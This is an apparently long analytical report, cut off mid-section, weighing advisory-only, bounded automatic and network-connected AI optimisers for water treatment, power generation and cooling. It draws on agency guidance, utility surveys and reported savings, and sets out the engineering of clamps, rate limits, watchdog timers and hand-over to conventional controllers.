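A fixed minimum dose would also stop the fall, and bounded control relies on limits of this kind. Supporters of advisory use reply that engineers can set limits only for hazards they foresee, whereas an operator can object to something nobody foresaw.

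Keeping the optimiser advisory can also limit the harm from a fault in software that many plants share. If a vendor installs the same faulty model at 43 plants with automatic control, all of them could start dosing wrongly on the same day. With advisory software, operators at each plant would have to follow the bad advice separately, and the first to refuse it could warn the others. This protection is weaker if operators follow nearly all advice without checking it, a habit known as automation bias.

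### Who answers for a setting

CISA and its partners write that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning the physical safety of people and equipment. Advisory-only use makes that responsibility easy to trace, because the SCADA log shows which operator entered the setpoint. Under automatic control, the vendor who trained the model, the engineer who set its limits and the manager who approved it could each blame the others after an incident. The agencies want utilities to settle these roles in advance. They also want the logs to identify an AI system separately, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's.

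Grid organisations hold a similar view. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, said in a November 2024 white paper that operators have the final input. ERCOT describes machine learning as decision support that gives operators recommendations so they can make faster, better-informed decisions at critical moments.

Some suppliers agree, at least in public. Alexander and Edwards (2026), in *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI. They're setting the standard*, give the rule as "AI recommends. Humans decide. Always." Austin Alexander is vice president for AI at Xylem, a water-technology company. David Torres, a product manager at Xylem Vue, takes a different position. In EA Water's *Human-AI integration is redefining digital water management operations*, Torres argues that utilities should not automate and fully delegate every decision. The article describes software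 agents that ask for explicit approval before certain predefined operations. Such an agent can carry out an operation once someone approves it, and other operations may need no approval. Both positions count as keeping a human in the loop, but only Alexander's resembles advisory-only use.

A guest column in Water Online (2026) argues that the human must stay in the loop "not as a formality but as a structural safeguard". That is hard to guarantee, because an operator who cannot see why the optimiser recommends a lower dose can still enter it, and will then be blamed for a decision they hardly made. Tools that explain a model's output might help, but CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether they are good enough for OT.

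Advisory use also keeps people in practice. One respondent to the US survey of water utilities feared that AI would stop staff from learning the job, leaving them unable to do it in an emergency if the AI went down. Operators who enter every setpoint stay familiar with the controls, but it is less certain that they still know how to choose a dose without help.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

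The fullest official support for human control comes from the guidance that nine agencies from seven countries published on 3 December 2025. CISA and ASD's ACSC led the work, joined by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and cyber-security agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

The agencies advise utilities to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency (delay). Some control tasks have strict timing requirements that an AI system may not meet. "Limit" allows exceptions, and where AI does act, the agencies expect safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, and points at which a person must intervene. In its own summary, NSA (2025) asks for a human in the loop in "critical decisions", which might not include routine overnight pumping.

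The agencies' firmest wording is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because they can hallucinate, meaning that they produce plausible but false statements. The warning applies less clearly to a regression model that predicts a coagulant dose, which can be badly wrong but does not invent facts. But hallucination is also a danger when a language model only advises, because the operator then decides based on false information. ERCOT's idea of using language models to recommend emergency actions would carry this risk even if staff made every decision.

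The agencies list ten kinds of risk. The last column below is an assessment of how much advisory-only use would reduce each one, and is not part of the guidance.

| Risk | What could go wrong | Effect of advisory-only use |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | An attacker manipulates the model or its data | Helps: the optimiser can mislead an operator but cannot command a pump |
| Data quality | Poor sensor data leads to poor output | Helps if the operator spots an implausible value |
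| Model drift | Accuracy falls as the plant changes | Helps a little: operators may notice that the advice is getting worse |
| Lack of explainability | Staff cannot diagnose or audit errors | Little help, though the operator can refuse the advice |
| Operator workload | False alarms distract staff | May make it worse, because there is more to read |
| Regulatory compliance | The utility cannot produce an audit trail | Helps: the log shows who entered each setpoint |
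| Dependency | Staff miss what the AI misses, and lose manual skills | Helps a little: staff still enter the settings |
| Interoperability | The AI does not work with older equipment | Helps: the optimiser only has to read data |
| Complexity | The whole system becomes harder to troubleshoot | Helps: the plant needs no automatic handover when the optimiser fails |
| Reliability | The AI makes a wrong critical decision | Helps only if the operator catches the mistake |

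Advisory-only use is most effective against the risks that come from giving software a path to the equipment. How much it helps against bad data and bad advice depends on how attentive the operator is.

Every action under the guidance is voluntary, according to its disclaimer, so any binding duty has to come from other rules. The agencies argue from engineering principles and give no failure rates for AI-controlled plants. They also tell utilities to consider, before buying AI, whether an established technology such as a timer would meet the need.

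The agencies' advice can therefore support several designs. A utility with an advisory-only optimiser follows it easily. A utility that uses an approve button also keeps a human in the loop, even though its software can send commands. A utility with bounded control could argue that its limits and intervention points satisfy the advice too.

### Surveys of water and grid operators

Many American utilities were cautious about AI before ChatGPT existed. For *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, researchers at Brigham Young University contacted 366 utilities, each serving at least 100,000 people, and received 49 valid replies. The twelve that had used AI reported only experiments, manual analyses or partial integrations.

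Those figures are now out of date, and they were imprecise even at the time. With 49 responses from a population of 493 large utilities, sampling error alone could shift a percentage by about 13 points in either direction. The 87% who did not answer the survey may also differ from those who did, especially since some wrote back that they did not know how to answer.

In written comments, several respondents valued AI as a source of "previous experience" but wanted humans to make the critical decisions. The researchers suggested starting with low-risk, data-heavy work such as assessing the condition of pipes. The survey gives weaker support for the claim about savings, because only two of the twelve AI users reported saving money and uncertainty about payback was among the most common barriers.

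Later surveys also describe an industry at an early stage of adopting AI. Vekaria (2023) interviewed and surveyed small, medium and large US utilities and found that they worried about trusting a "black box" in real operations. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a survey of 100 professionals, describes AI adoption as "almost nonexistent".

Alexander and Edwards describe more activity, with 107 AI projects that utilities led across five regions in 2025. The two accounts are compatible, because a project can be a small pilot or have nothing to do with pumps. Their examples include Hampton Roads Sanitation District in Virginia, which has piloted generative AI to optimise power use and chemical dosing, and DC Water, whose chatbot answers customers' billing questions.

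CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, surveyed organisations in 26 countries about their use of AI and the barriers to it. It also asked five system operators and one vendor how AI could improve their existing processes without compromising the strengths of their current systems. In asking this, CIGRE assumed that the existing system stays in charge. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) analyses answers from about 110 experts, 52% of them from system operators and utilities, and describes work in the field as scattered among separate projects and organisations. Operators therefore have little pooled experience from which to judge how often these tools fail.

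People who urge caution about AI are often keen to use it. *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector*, a September 2026 Water Online column by six specialists, announces a guide to safe use. The specialists see some truth both in the promises about generative AI and in the warnings about connecting it to critical infrastructure, but they think neither extreme helps a utility decide what to do today.

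### Savings from advice alone

The American Water Works Association (AWWA) reports that only 43% of utilities in its latest industry survey are very or fully able to cover the cost of operations through rates and fees. An advisory optimiser that saved no money would therefore be hard to justify, even if it were safe.

The best evidence that advice can save money comes from *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, which Souradip Datta and Teresa Crisp published in Wastewater Digest in May 2026. It reports results from six US utilities. Datta and Crisp are engineers at Jacobs, which supplies the service, so they have an interest in its success.

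Their models learn from several years of each plant's data, including SCADA records, laboratory results, weather and maintenance history. They recommend settings that have worked in similar conditions. The recommendation can arrive as a notification on the operator's phone or tablet, and the operator accepts or declines it. The software records the choice and the outcome.

| Utility | What the advice covered | Reported result | Share of advice accepted |
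|---|---|---|---|
| Pima County, Arizona | Disinfectant | 49% lower feed rate | Nearly 100% |
| Pima County, Arizona | Aeration blowers | 10–20% less power in the first month | 90% |
| Wilmington, Delaware | Sodium hypochlorite, a disinfectant | 20% saving, about $250,000 a year | Not given |
| Woonsocket, Rhode Island | Ferric chloride, which removes phosphorus | 15% lower dose | About 40% at first |
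| Vancouver, Washington | Polymer, which helps to remove water from sludge | 10% lower dose | Rose above 70% |
| Clovis, California | Aeration | 15–25% less power per unit | Not given |
| Woodland-Davis, California | Treatment chemicals | 10–15% saving | Not given |

These are large savings for software that needed almost no new equipment. The only instrument Jacobs added was an ammonia probe at Clovis. The Clovis plant treats about a tenth as much water as the Pima County plant and already had advanced SCADA controls, so the savings do not seem to depend on a plant being large or badly run. The dollar savings vary a lot. A tenth off Vancouver's polymer bill of just over $600,000 is a little more than $60,000 a year, about a quarter of Wilmington's expected saving.

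The Wilmington case suggests that much of the saving comes from cutting disinfectant that operators had added as insurance. Laboratory tests for bacteria take one to three days, so operators could not tell immediately whether a dose was enough. Pima County's old dosing was similarly conservative. A 49% cut suggests that the old margin was very generous, and more frequent testing with an ordinary dosing table might have removed part of it. Datta and Crisp report perfect permit compliance at Pima County but not how close the plant came to its limits before and after the change, so some of the disinfectant it cut may have been useful protection against unexpected conditions.

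The delay at Wilmington also limits what an operator can check. The model sends eight recommendations a day, so an operator may have to judge eight to 24 of them before the laboratory result for the first one arrives. The operator can reject a strange number, but cannot learn from results that day whether a slightly low dose is safe. An automatic controller would face the same delay.

Woonsocket has the most puzzling result. If operators accepted 40% of the recommendations and otherwise kept the old dose, the accepted ones would have had to cut the dose by an average of 37.5% to produce an overall fall of 15%. That is possible, but acceptance may also have risen later, or operators may have learned from the advice and lowered the dose without formally accepting it. Cleaner incoming water could also have contributed. How much of the fall was due to the optimiser depends on which of these explanations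 apply.

A control group would help to separate them, but Datta and Crisp report none. They compare each plant with its own past. This is a weak test, particularly of the blower result, because the weather in one month can change how much air the bacteria need. They do not report how many recommendations were wrong, or how often operators refused or accepted bad advice. Without those numbers, a 90% acceptance rate could mean that the advice was good or that staff had stopped checking it. They also do not report what the service costs.

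The results also do not show what share of the possible savings advice captures (*f* in the comparison above). Measuring it would require running the same plant under both advice and automatic control. The share is probably high for a reservoir whose operator changes one number twice a day. It may be lower for aeration, where demand can shift between notifications. Savings reported under closed-loop control are part of the case for going beyond advice.

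The Jacobs systems are also advisory but not isolated, at least where they send recommendations to phones instead of a second monitor in the control room.

An advisory optimiser makes a proper trial fairly cheap. The software could calculate doses continuously but show them to operators only in randomly chosen weeks, while engineers logged chemical use, water quality and every recommendation an independent reviewer judged wrong. At Wilmington's rate of saving, hiding the advice for half of a twelve-week trial would cost about $29,000 in lost savings. The utility would have to run the trial when it first introduced the optimiser, because operators who had already learned that a lower dose works would probably keep using it in weeks without advice.

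## The case for letting the optimiser act within fixed limits

Supporters of bounded control think waiting for approval wastes much of an optimiser's value. Operators have other work, so they may read advice late or not at all, and some processes change faster than anyone can approve new settings. Utilities already trust automatic controllers to run pumps and valves unattended. On this view, a utility should let the optimiser write setpoints and rely on simple, separate logic to keep them within a safe range.

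### What approval costs

A pilot at Moulton Niguel Water District in southern California shows how little a utility may use an optimiser's advice. *Advancing Demand Response in the Water Sector* (Good, Musabandesu and colleagues, 2024) describes WaterWatch, advisory software that combines a hydraulic model of the pipe network with machine learning to recommend when to pump. Operators controlled the pumps themselves. They opened WaterWatch 31 times in 2021, for about an hour and a half on average.

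The researchers compared pumping energy in the ten days before each session with the five days after it. After adjusting for month, hour and water sales, they found that energy use was 4.03% lower after a session. The five-day periods covered 1,624 hours, less than a fifth of the year, and the total saving was 57.77 MWh. They project an annual saving of 311.58 MWh if operators used the software weekly, but that figure applies the saving to every hour of the year. If the effect lasts five days, weekly sessions would cover five days in seven and save about 223 MWh a year.

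The 4.03% is uncertain too. Operators chose when to open the software, and may have done so in weeks when they had time to think about pumping anyway. The pilot also ran during the pandemic, and staff did not finish setting up remote access until May. Operators used WaterWatch as a simulator to learn from, so nobody knows what they would have saved by following its recommendations directly.

Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that Google's data-centre operators followed their optimiser's advice and learned some better practices from it, but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

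An optimiser that recalculates every five minutes produces 288 recommendations a day. Approving them at one minute each would take an operator almost five hours. Martha White, a co-founder of RLCore, argues in WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* that operators don't have time to sit at a terminal changing a dose every five minutes.

Speed matters only if the process changes quickly, as aeration does. Matthew Melendrez, a manager at Eastern Municipal Water District, also in southern California, told Rockwell Automation that conditions in the basins change practically every minute and that the large tanks respond to an adjustment only after a lag. A reservoir whose stop level changes twice a day doesn't need an optimiser that acts within minutes.

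Supporters also point to utilities' existing automation. Good and colleagues note that water utilities usually start and stop pumps by rules tied to tank level, pressure or time of day, because a fixed schedule fails when demand differs from the forecast. An optimiser can adjust the trigger levels and leave the rule running, so the tank still refills if the forecast is wrong.

Grid control rooms use automatic generation control, a program that adjusts the output of power stations to maintain the grid's frequency and its scheduled power exchanges with neighbouring grids. In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) consider repetitive tasks good candidates for at least partial automation, because boredom makes mistakes more likely. They add that staff must be able to take manual control if a new tool malfunctions.

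Trust in these older controllers doesn't automatically extend to a learned optimiser, so bounded control surrounds it with rules that engineers can read.

### Clamps, timers and hand-over

Suppose an optimiser chooses the dissolved-oxygen setpoint for an aeration basin, and a conventional controller adjusts the blowers to hold it. The simplest safeguard is a clamp, which the PLC applies to every proposal:

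$$s_{\text{applied}} = \min(\max(s_{\text{proposed}},\,L),\,U)$$

*L* and *U* are the lower and upper limits, here 1.0 and 2.5 milligrams per litre. If the optimiser proposes 0.4, the PLC applies 1.0. A missing or garbled value needs a separate check, because the formula assumes a valid number.

A clamp can hide a serious fault, because a proposal of 0.4 and a proposal of 1.0 have the same effect on the blowers. The PLC should log both the proposed and the applied value, and raise an alarm if the optimiser keeps hitting a limit. Such records may be rare. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read and done, or why.

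The PLC can also cap the change at each step:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + \min(\max(p_t - s_{t-1},\,-r),\,r)$$

Here *p* is the proposal after the clamp, *s* is the applied setpoint and *r* is the largest permitted change. If *r* is 0.1 every five minutes, a fall from 2.0 to 1.0 takes ten steps, or about 50 minutes, which gives staff time to respond to an alarm. This limit does not prevent slow drift, such as the chlorine dose that fell 2% at a time.

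Google ran these checks in two places. The AI system checked its own proposals against limits that operators had defined, and the data centre's local control system then checked them against a separate set. A fault in the optimiser can disable the first check but should leave the second intact. This works only if the optimiser's account has no permission to change *L*, *U* or *r* in the local controller.

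A watchdog timer guards against the optimiser stopping. The optimiser adds one to a counter each time it finishes a calculation, and the PLC restarts the timer whenever the counter changes. If the counter does not change for fifteen minutes, the PLC returns to its fallback setpoint. The PLC monitors a counter rather than the setpoint because a working optimiser may output the same setpoint for hours. The count has to come from the calculation because a communications program can keep sending messages after the optimiser has frozen. The PLC should also check the age of the data, since the optimiser can keep calculating from measurements that have stopped updating.

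A monitor watches results instead of settings. In the aeration basin it might track ammonia at the outlet, and hand control to a simple controller that engineers have already verified if ammonia rises too far. It has to act while that controller still has time to recover:

$$\text{hand-over level} = \text{permitted level} - (\text{fastest rise} \times \text{recovery time})$$

If the permit allows 5 milligrams of ammonia per litre, the level can rise by 1 milligram per litre an hour, and extra air takes two hours to work, the monitor should hand over control at 3 milligrams per litre. The optimiser has little room to operate when a process deteriorates quickly and recovers slowly.

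The hand-over must not itself jolt the plant. When the optimiser writes only setpoints, the conventional controller never stops running, and the PLC can move the setpoint back gradually. If the optimiser commands the blower speed directly, a standby PID controller has to take over. Its integral term, which adds up past error, may have grown very large while its output had no effect. The PLC can avoid a sudden change by setting that term so that the first command equals the present speed:

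$$I_0 = u_{\text{now}} - K_p\,e$$

*I*₀ is the starting value of the integral term and *u* is the present command. The derivative term is left out for simplicity. Afterwards, a person should decide when to restore the optimiser, because an automatic return could switch the plant back and forth between two controllers.

Utilities can widen the limits in stages. The aeration optimiser might give only advice for three months, then write setpoints between 1.8 and 2.2, and use the full range after a winter without trouble. Google began direct control with a narrow range, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen it later.

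Zhu (2026), in *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架*, describes a similar proposal by researchers in China for language-model agents in grid control rooms. The agents' outputs would be limited to a set of safe actions, and people could take over. The agents would start with tasks such as forecasting and incident analysis, then gain authority in three stages. This is a design, and no one has yet shown that it works on a grid.

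### Google's cooling system and what followed

In 2016, Google announced that an AI system had cut cooling energy at its data centres by 40%. The system was advisory, and operators vetted and carried out its recommendations. By August 2018, Google had moved to direct control at several data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud used readings from thousands of sensors to predict the effects of possible actions. The AI discarded low-confidence actions and sent the best of the rest to the data centre. Operators could leave AI control at any time and return to conventional rules.

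Gamble and Gao report that the improvement over historical performance rose from 12% at the launch of direct control to about 30% nine months later. They attribute the rise to more training data. They had no comparison group of data centres under the old rules, so changes in weather or equipment could account for some of the rise.

DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane ran a better experiment when they adapted the method to two commercial sites. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes software that learns which actions reduce energy use. Every five minutes, the software wrote setpoints and switched equipment on and off, and the building's own control system could alter any action it classed as unsafe.

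At each step the software sampled about 100,000 actions that satisfied its fixed limits. A group of neural networks then predicted what each action would do to energy use and to conditions such as water temperature. The software kept an action only if

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where *μ* is the average prediction for a measured condition, *σ* is how much the networks disagree, *α* sets the degree of caution and *u* is the limit. An action with uncertain effects therefore had to leave a wider margin. From those that passed, the software usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again counting uncertainty against it.

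The trials lasted three months at each site. Control alternated daily between the AI and Trane's rules, which engineers had tuned beforehand. The researchers excluded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI cut energy use by 9% at a university and 13% at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. It broke the limits on measured conditions about as often as Trane's controller. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy demand, when most of the equipment has to run hard under either controller.

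The trials also revealed a weakness in learning from a period of advice alone. The old controller had repeated many of the same settings, so models trained on its records often predicted energy use from the other measurements, without using the settings. These models fitted past data well but were little help in choosing an action. The software therefore sometimes deliberately tried actions with uncertain effects, and retrained itself daily on the results. A waterworks would have to decide whether to allow such experiments on drinking water. Daily retraining would also mean that the model running the plant always differed slightly from the one staff had tested.

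Other researchers are cautious about how far the results extend. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live experiments, not a broad, lasting roll-out. A data centre's cooling demand is also steadier than most buildings', and overheated servers don't endanger public health the way a fault in water treatment can.

### Water and wastewater plants

Eastern Municipal Water District tested closed-loop control at a plant that treats 7 million gallons of wastewater a day. The AI adjusted the existing PID controller, which moved the air valves without anyone approving each change. The district ran the old control for one month and the AI for the next. Air use fell by as much as 31%, and Rockwell Automation reports that the district still uses the system.

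Flow and temperature could have differed between the two months, and "as much as" describes the best result, not the average. The old controller was also a weak baseline. Melendrez said it "didn't really function" and that staff regularly had to take over. A well-tuned conventional controller might have achieved part of the gain.

Steadier control is estimated to save 960 kWh a day, or $42,000 a year, and a lower oxygen target another 1,370 kWh a day, or $60,000 a year. A person could approve the lower target once, but it is probably safe only because the automatic control holds oxygen close to it. An advisory optimiser that suggested the lower target but left the old controller in place might therefore have made the plant less reliable.

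South Korean plants give software the most authority. At K-water's Hwaseong plant, AI manages filtration, valves and dosing, according to AWWA. Meeting notes published by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describe human involvement in the calculated doses as minimal, though the plant still has 25 employees. Blue Dot Network reports reductions of 10% in power and 14% in chemicals, while Shin reports a 4% cut in chemicals for K-water's project there. Neither describes the baseline, so the difference is hard to explain.

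In a 2024 in-house trial, SK Ecoplant put a wastewater plant's blowers under automatic AI control and cut their energy use by about 37.2%, Asia Business Daily reports. Blowers at such plants mostly run at a high level because staff find it difficult to keep adjusting them. That supports the argument that people are too busy to optimise, but it also makes a large saving easier to achieve.

In a system from the Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology (KICT), seven AI models predict the coagulant dose once an hour, and a digital twin of the plant tests each prediction before the plant uses it. Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* reports that chemical use fell by an average of 6.88% during a 12-week verification, while the water stayed clear. An operator could approve a dose every hour, so the case for automatic control here rests less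 on speed than on reliability overnight.

The evidence from Cape Town is weaker. The Global Infrastructure Hub, which the G20 founded, reports that i2O's pressure-optimisation software reduced burst pipes there by 58% and leakage by 38%, but gives no dates, baseline or trial design. It describes both AI that operates valves in real time and operators who check recommendations before acting on them, so it is unclear whether the software wrote setpoints in Cape Town. Lower pressure reduces leakage however it is controlled, so a simple timer that lowered pressure at night would have achieved some of the same effect.

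RLTune, which RLCore launched in 2026, writes setpoints itself to adjust chemical doses, pumps and blowers, and operators can take over. WaterWorld reports a simulated saving of 15–20% for one customer with a monthly power bill of about $250,000. RLCore's chief executive, Ganesh Rao, expected live data within two months and said the company would be happy with 5%.

### Power stations and grids

Coal-fired power stations have used learned closed-loop control for decades. By 1998, a neural-network system called NeuSIGHT had advised operators on boilers from 146 to 800 MW, and several sites let it control combustion directly, according to *Neural network-based combustion optimization reduces NOx emissions while improving performance*. POWER Magazine later described a plan for five closed-loop optimisers at the three-unit Baldwin station in Illinois. It also reported that in a 30-day test on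 another 600 MW unit, a neural network that made continuous adjustments without operator action lowered nitrogen oxide emissions by about 19%.

A newer system ran on a coal unit at PacifiCorp's Hunter station in Utah, according to NETL, a US government energy laboratory. In a project from 2019 to 2023, engineers installed new sensors in the boiler and let neural networks adjust it as grid demand changed. Taber International's *Deployment of Dynamic Neural Network Optimization to Minimize Heat Rate During Ramping* reports about 2% better fuel efficiency and at least 10% lower nitrogen oxide emissions than without optimisation. Five other US units already used similar methods, and six more installations were scheduled.

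*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a live system in four Chinese coal plants that is advisory rather than closed-loop. It recommends settings for 70 to 100 valves and other controls, and operators refer to them when adjusting combustion. The designers ruled out experiments on the real boiler because a bad control policy could be disastrous. Instead, they trained the software on past records and a learned simulator, and penalised simulated results that strayed far from the records. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) reports that the system raised combustion efficiency by up to 0.31–0.52% within about an hour in live tests. Zhan and colleagues calculate that a half-per-cent gain in efficiency would save a 600 MW unit more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year.

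There is much less evidence from live operation for learned control of the grid itself. In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested an agent on tens of thousands of simulated scenarios, but on a model grid with only 14 connection points. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control*, Thayer and Overbye (2020) simulated grids with up to 500 connection points and found that the technique did not consistently beat conventional methods. At the time, human operators did most of the voltage control on real transmission grids.

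Newer projects don't always make clear how much authority the software has. In *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation*, Wang (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Chinese company launched an AI-powered operating model for a 10-gigawatt hydro, wind and solar base. That term could describe software that sends commands or software that only plans. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools that manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

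### Comparing savings

The reported savings from direct control are not consistently larger than those from advice, which include the results from Jacobs's six US utilities.

| Process | Advice | Direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Google in 2016: 40% less energy | Google in 2018: about 30%; Luo and colleagues: 9% and 13% |
| Wastewater aeration | Jacobs: 10–25% less power | Eastern Municipal: up to 31% less air; SK Ecoplant: 37% less blower energy |
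| Treatment chemicals | Jacobs: 10–49% less | KICT: 7% less; Hwaseong: 4% or 14% less |
| Pumping | Moulton Niguel: 4% less energy for five days after each use | No live result for RLTune yet |
| Coal boilers | DeepThermal: up to 0.5% higher combustion efficiency | Hunter: about 2% better fuel efficiency |

None of these pairs isolates the effect of approval. The aeration figures favour direct control, but they come from different plants, and one is for air use while the others are for energy use. The Hunter project added sensors as well as automatic control. Google's figures come closest to a before-and-after comparison. They seem to favour advice, but the later system worked within narrower limits, and Google may have measured the two savings differently. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that savings figures for AI cooling are not always directly comparable and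 may not predict what another operator would save.

A utility could measure the effect of requiring operator approval by running the same optimiser, within the same limits, with and without it. For pumping, it could alternate days of approval with days of direct control and compare hours with similar demand, as Luo and colleagues did with their two controllers. Aeration would need longer periods, because the bacteria take time to adjust. The utility should count the recommendations that operators missed as well as those they refused, since missed advice is a large part of the argument for automatic control.

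K-water's own figures suggest that at most about half of its reported saving depends on direct control. Shin reports a saving of $6.8 million a year for the 43 plants, but $3.15 million of that comes from fewer equipment inspections and $0.25 million from preventing accidents with cameras, neither of which needs an optimiser that changes settings. The remaining $3.38 million, or about $79,000 per plant, comes from savings on chemicals and electricity.

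If advice captured 80% of that, direct control would add about $16,000 a year per plant, half the earlier estimate. If advice captured only 19%, the share of the year that fell within five days of a session at Moulton Niguel, direct control would add about $64,000. One extra $30 million incident in about 470 years of plant operation would cancel that larger gain. The financial case for direct control is therefore fairly weak for drinking water unless it also prevents incidents.

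### Settings that are safe only on their own

The main objection to bounded control is that settings can each be within their limits but harmful in combination. How well chlorine disinfects depends roughly on its concentration multiplied by the time it stays in contact with the water. Suppose a plant needs this product to be at least 20 mg·min/L, and the limits allow concentrations from 0.5 to 1.5 mg/L and contact times from 20 to 60 minutes. An optimiser could lower the concentration to 0.5 mg/L to save chemicals and lower the tank level to reduce pumping, which would shorten the contact time to 20 minutes. Both values are within their limits, but their product is 10 mg·min/L, half of what the plant needs.

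Repeating an action that is harmless once can also cause harm. For example, starting a pump many times in an hour can overheat its motor, and a cap on each change would not prevent this if it allowed every individual start.

Supporters reply that engineers can limit combinations and sequences too. The PLC can multiply concentration by contact time and reject any proposal that brings the product below 20, and it can count pump starts. But somebody has to think of each rule. The cooling system that Luo and colleagues built had 59 limits on its actions and another 24 on measured conditions. Building managers could easily tell whether a given situation broke a rule, but found it very hard to list all the rules in advance. Some limits combined to rule out every action, so engineers had to work out which ones were necessary. Some harms took several steps to develop, so the software had to predict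 further ahead to avoid them.

A monitor can catch dangerous combinations of settings without having a list of them. If ammonia starts to rise, the monitor can switch to the simple controller, whatever settings caused the rise. This works when a reliable sensor shows the harm early and the process can recover, as in aeration or in pumping to a tank with a good reserve. It works much less well for disinfection, because the water may have reached customers before the laboratory results for bacteria arrive. The plant then has to rely on a minimum value for disinfectant concentration multiplied by contact time, and on engineers having set that minimum correctly.

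Limits and monitors don't give the optimiser information that only people have. In Rao's example, an operator knows that an American football game will raise the load on the plant, but the software does not. RLCore addresses this by letting the operator take over, which helps only if someone is paying attention before the load arrives.

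## The case for connecting the optimiser to outside networks

Supporters of connection argue that an isolated optimiser can't look up information such as football fixtures for itself, and that isolation deprives the utility of prompt updates, outside help and the best AI models. Their case is strongest for small utilities, which can't hire data scientists or buy powerful computers.

The risk of an outside connection depends largely on which computer the utility connects. An advisory optimiser fed by a one-way gateway can have an ordinary internet connection without opening a route to the pumps. An optimiser that writes setpoints already has such a route, and anyone who reaches the optimiser from outside might use it. Isolation therefore has the greatest drawbacks at plants where the utility wants automatic control or keeps the optimiser itself behind an air gap.

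### Weather and price feeds

Suppose the town with the 6,000 m³ reservoir switches to a tariff that follows the wholesale market. Sunshine will push the price down to €0.05 per kWh from 11:00 to 15:00, while the night and the other day hours cost the same as before. An optimiser with access to these prices moves its four hours of daytime pumping into the cheap period, and the day's bill is 8 × €20 + 4 × €10 = €200. Without that access, it pumps from 14:00 to 18:00, when only the first hour is cheap, and the bill is €320.

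The utility could save that €120 without a live feed, because European power exchanges publish each day's prices the afternoon before and someone could type them in once a day. If that takes ten minutes and staff time costs €40 an hour, the work costs about €2,400 a year, which 21 days of saving €120 would cover. A file of prices is also among the easiest imports to check, because every entry should be a number within a known range.

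Weather can change faster than a daily file is updated. The software at Windeck adjusts its sludge pumps several hours before heavy rain, and yesterday's forecast may miss a thunderstorm. An isolated plant could use its own rain gauges and sewer-level sensors, but they give less warning. A daily file is also too slow for a utility that a grid operator pays to cut its power demand within minutes. The grid operator could telephone the control room, but the utility might then not qualify for the services that require the fastest response.

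### Learning from many plants

Pooled data would help with the muddy storm water that a model trained at one plant fails to handle. If such a storm hits any given plant once in 20 years, five years of records from one plant have about a 23% chance of including one. Five years of records from 43 plants, the number in K-water's roll-out, would include about eleven. Some of these would be the same storm hitting neighbouring plants, and rivers differ, but the pooled records would still cover far more storms than those of any one plant.

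Pooling requires each plant to send out data and receive a model, but not continuously. Each plant could export its data one way, and a central team could send back a retrained model every month on portable media. If checking and installing it took four hours, 43 plants would spend 2,064 hours a year, a little more than one full-time job. At $50 an hour, this would cost $2,400 per plant a year, about 3% of what K-water reports saving per plant on chemicals and electricity. The model would arrive up to a month late, but that matters little for lessons from rare storms. One plant could also use the delay to try the new model before the rest install it.

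Central monitoring also works with one-way export. One engineer can watch twenty sites, but can't change anything at them without a return path, so somebody may have to drive out. The town's reservoir has four hours of reserve to cover the drive, but a chlorine fault might send badly treated water to customers in that time. A utility can keep remote control without connecting to the internet by using its own radio or fibre links, if it can afford to maintain them.

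### Security updates and vendor support

Delayed updates leave known flaws open. If staff need three days to test a security fix, a connected plant is exposed for three days after the fix appears. An isolated plant that imports updates once a quarter waits another month and a half on average, so it is exposed for about 48 days, sixteen times as long. The isolated plant is still safer if isolation cuts the chance of a successful attack on any given day by a factor of more than sixteen. Staff can also import an urgent fix separately, which takes a few hours of work and removes most of the delay.

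AI makes slow patching more dangerous because it helps attackers find and use flaws. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had used a flaw that AI is believed to have discovered and turned into a working attack, according to ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026). But that was a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix, so prompt updates would not have helped at first. Some plants can't get updates at all. NCSC notes that OT networks frequently contain obsolete products, and asks operators to consider them before adding connections. Connecting an obsolete device exposes it to attack without bringing it any fixes.

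Remote support saves the vendor a journey. If the reservoir's optimiser breaks and an engineer takes three days to arrive, the utility loses €360 in savings, which is probably less than the visit costs. A vendor who can see exported data may be able to diagnose the fault and talk an operator through the repair by telephone, though this takes up the operator's time and works badly for complicated repairs. Waterfall Security markets its one-way gateways for this kind of vendor monitoring and for feeding cloud services.

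Vendor access is worth more when the fault is in a PLC or SCADA server that the plant can't run without. A relayed session, open only during the repair, gives the utility most of the benefit without a permanent connection. But someone has to open the session and watch it, and a small utility may have nobody on duty at night.

### Models too large for the site

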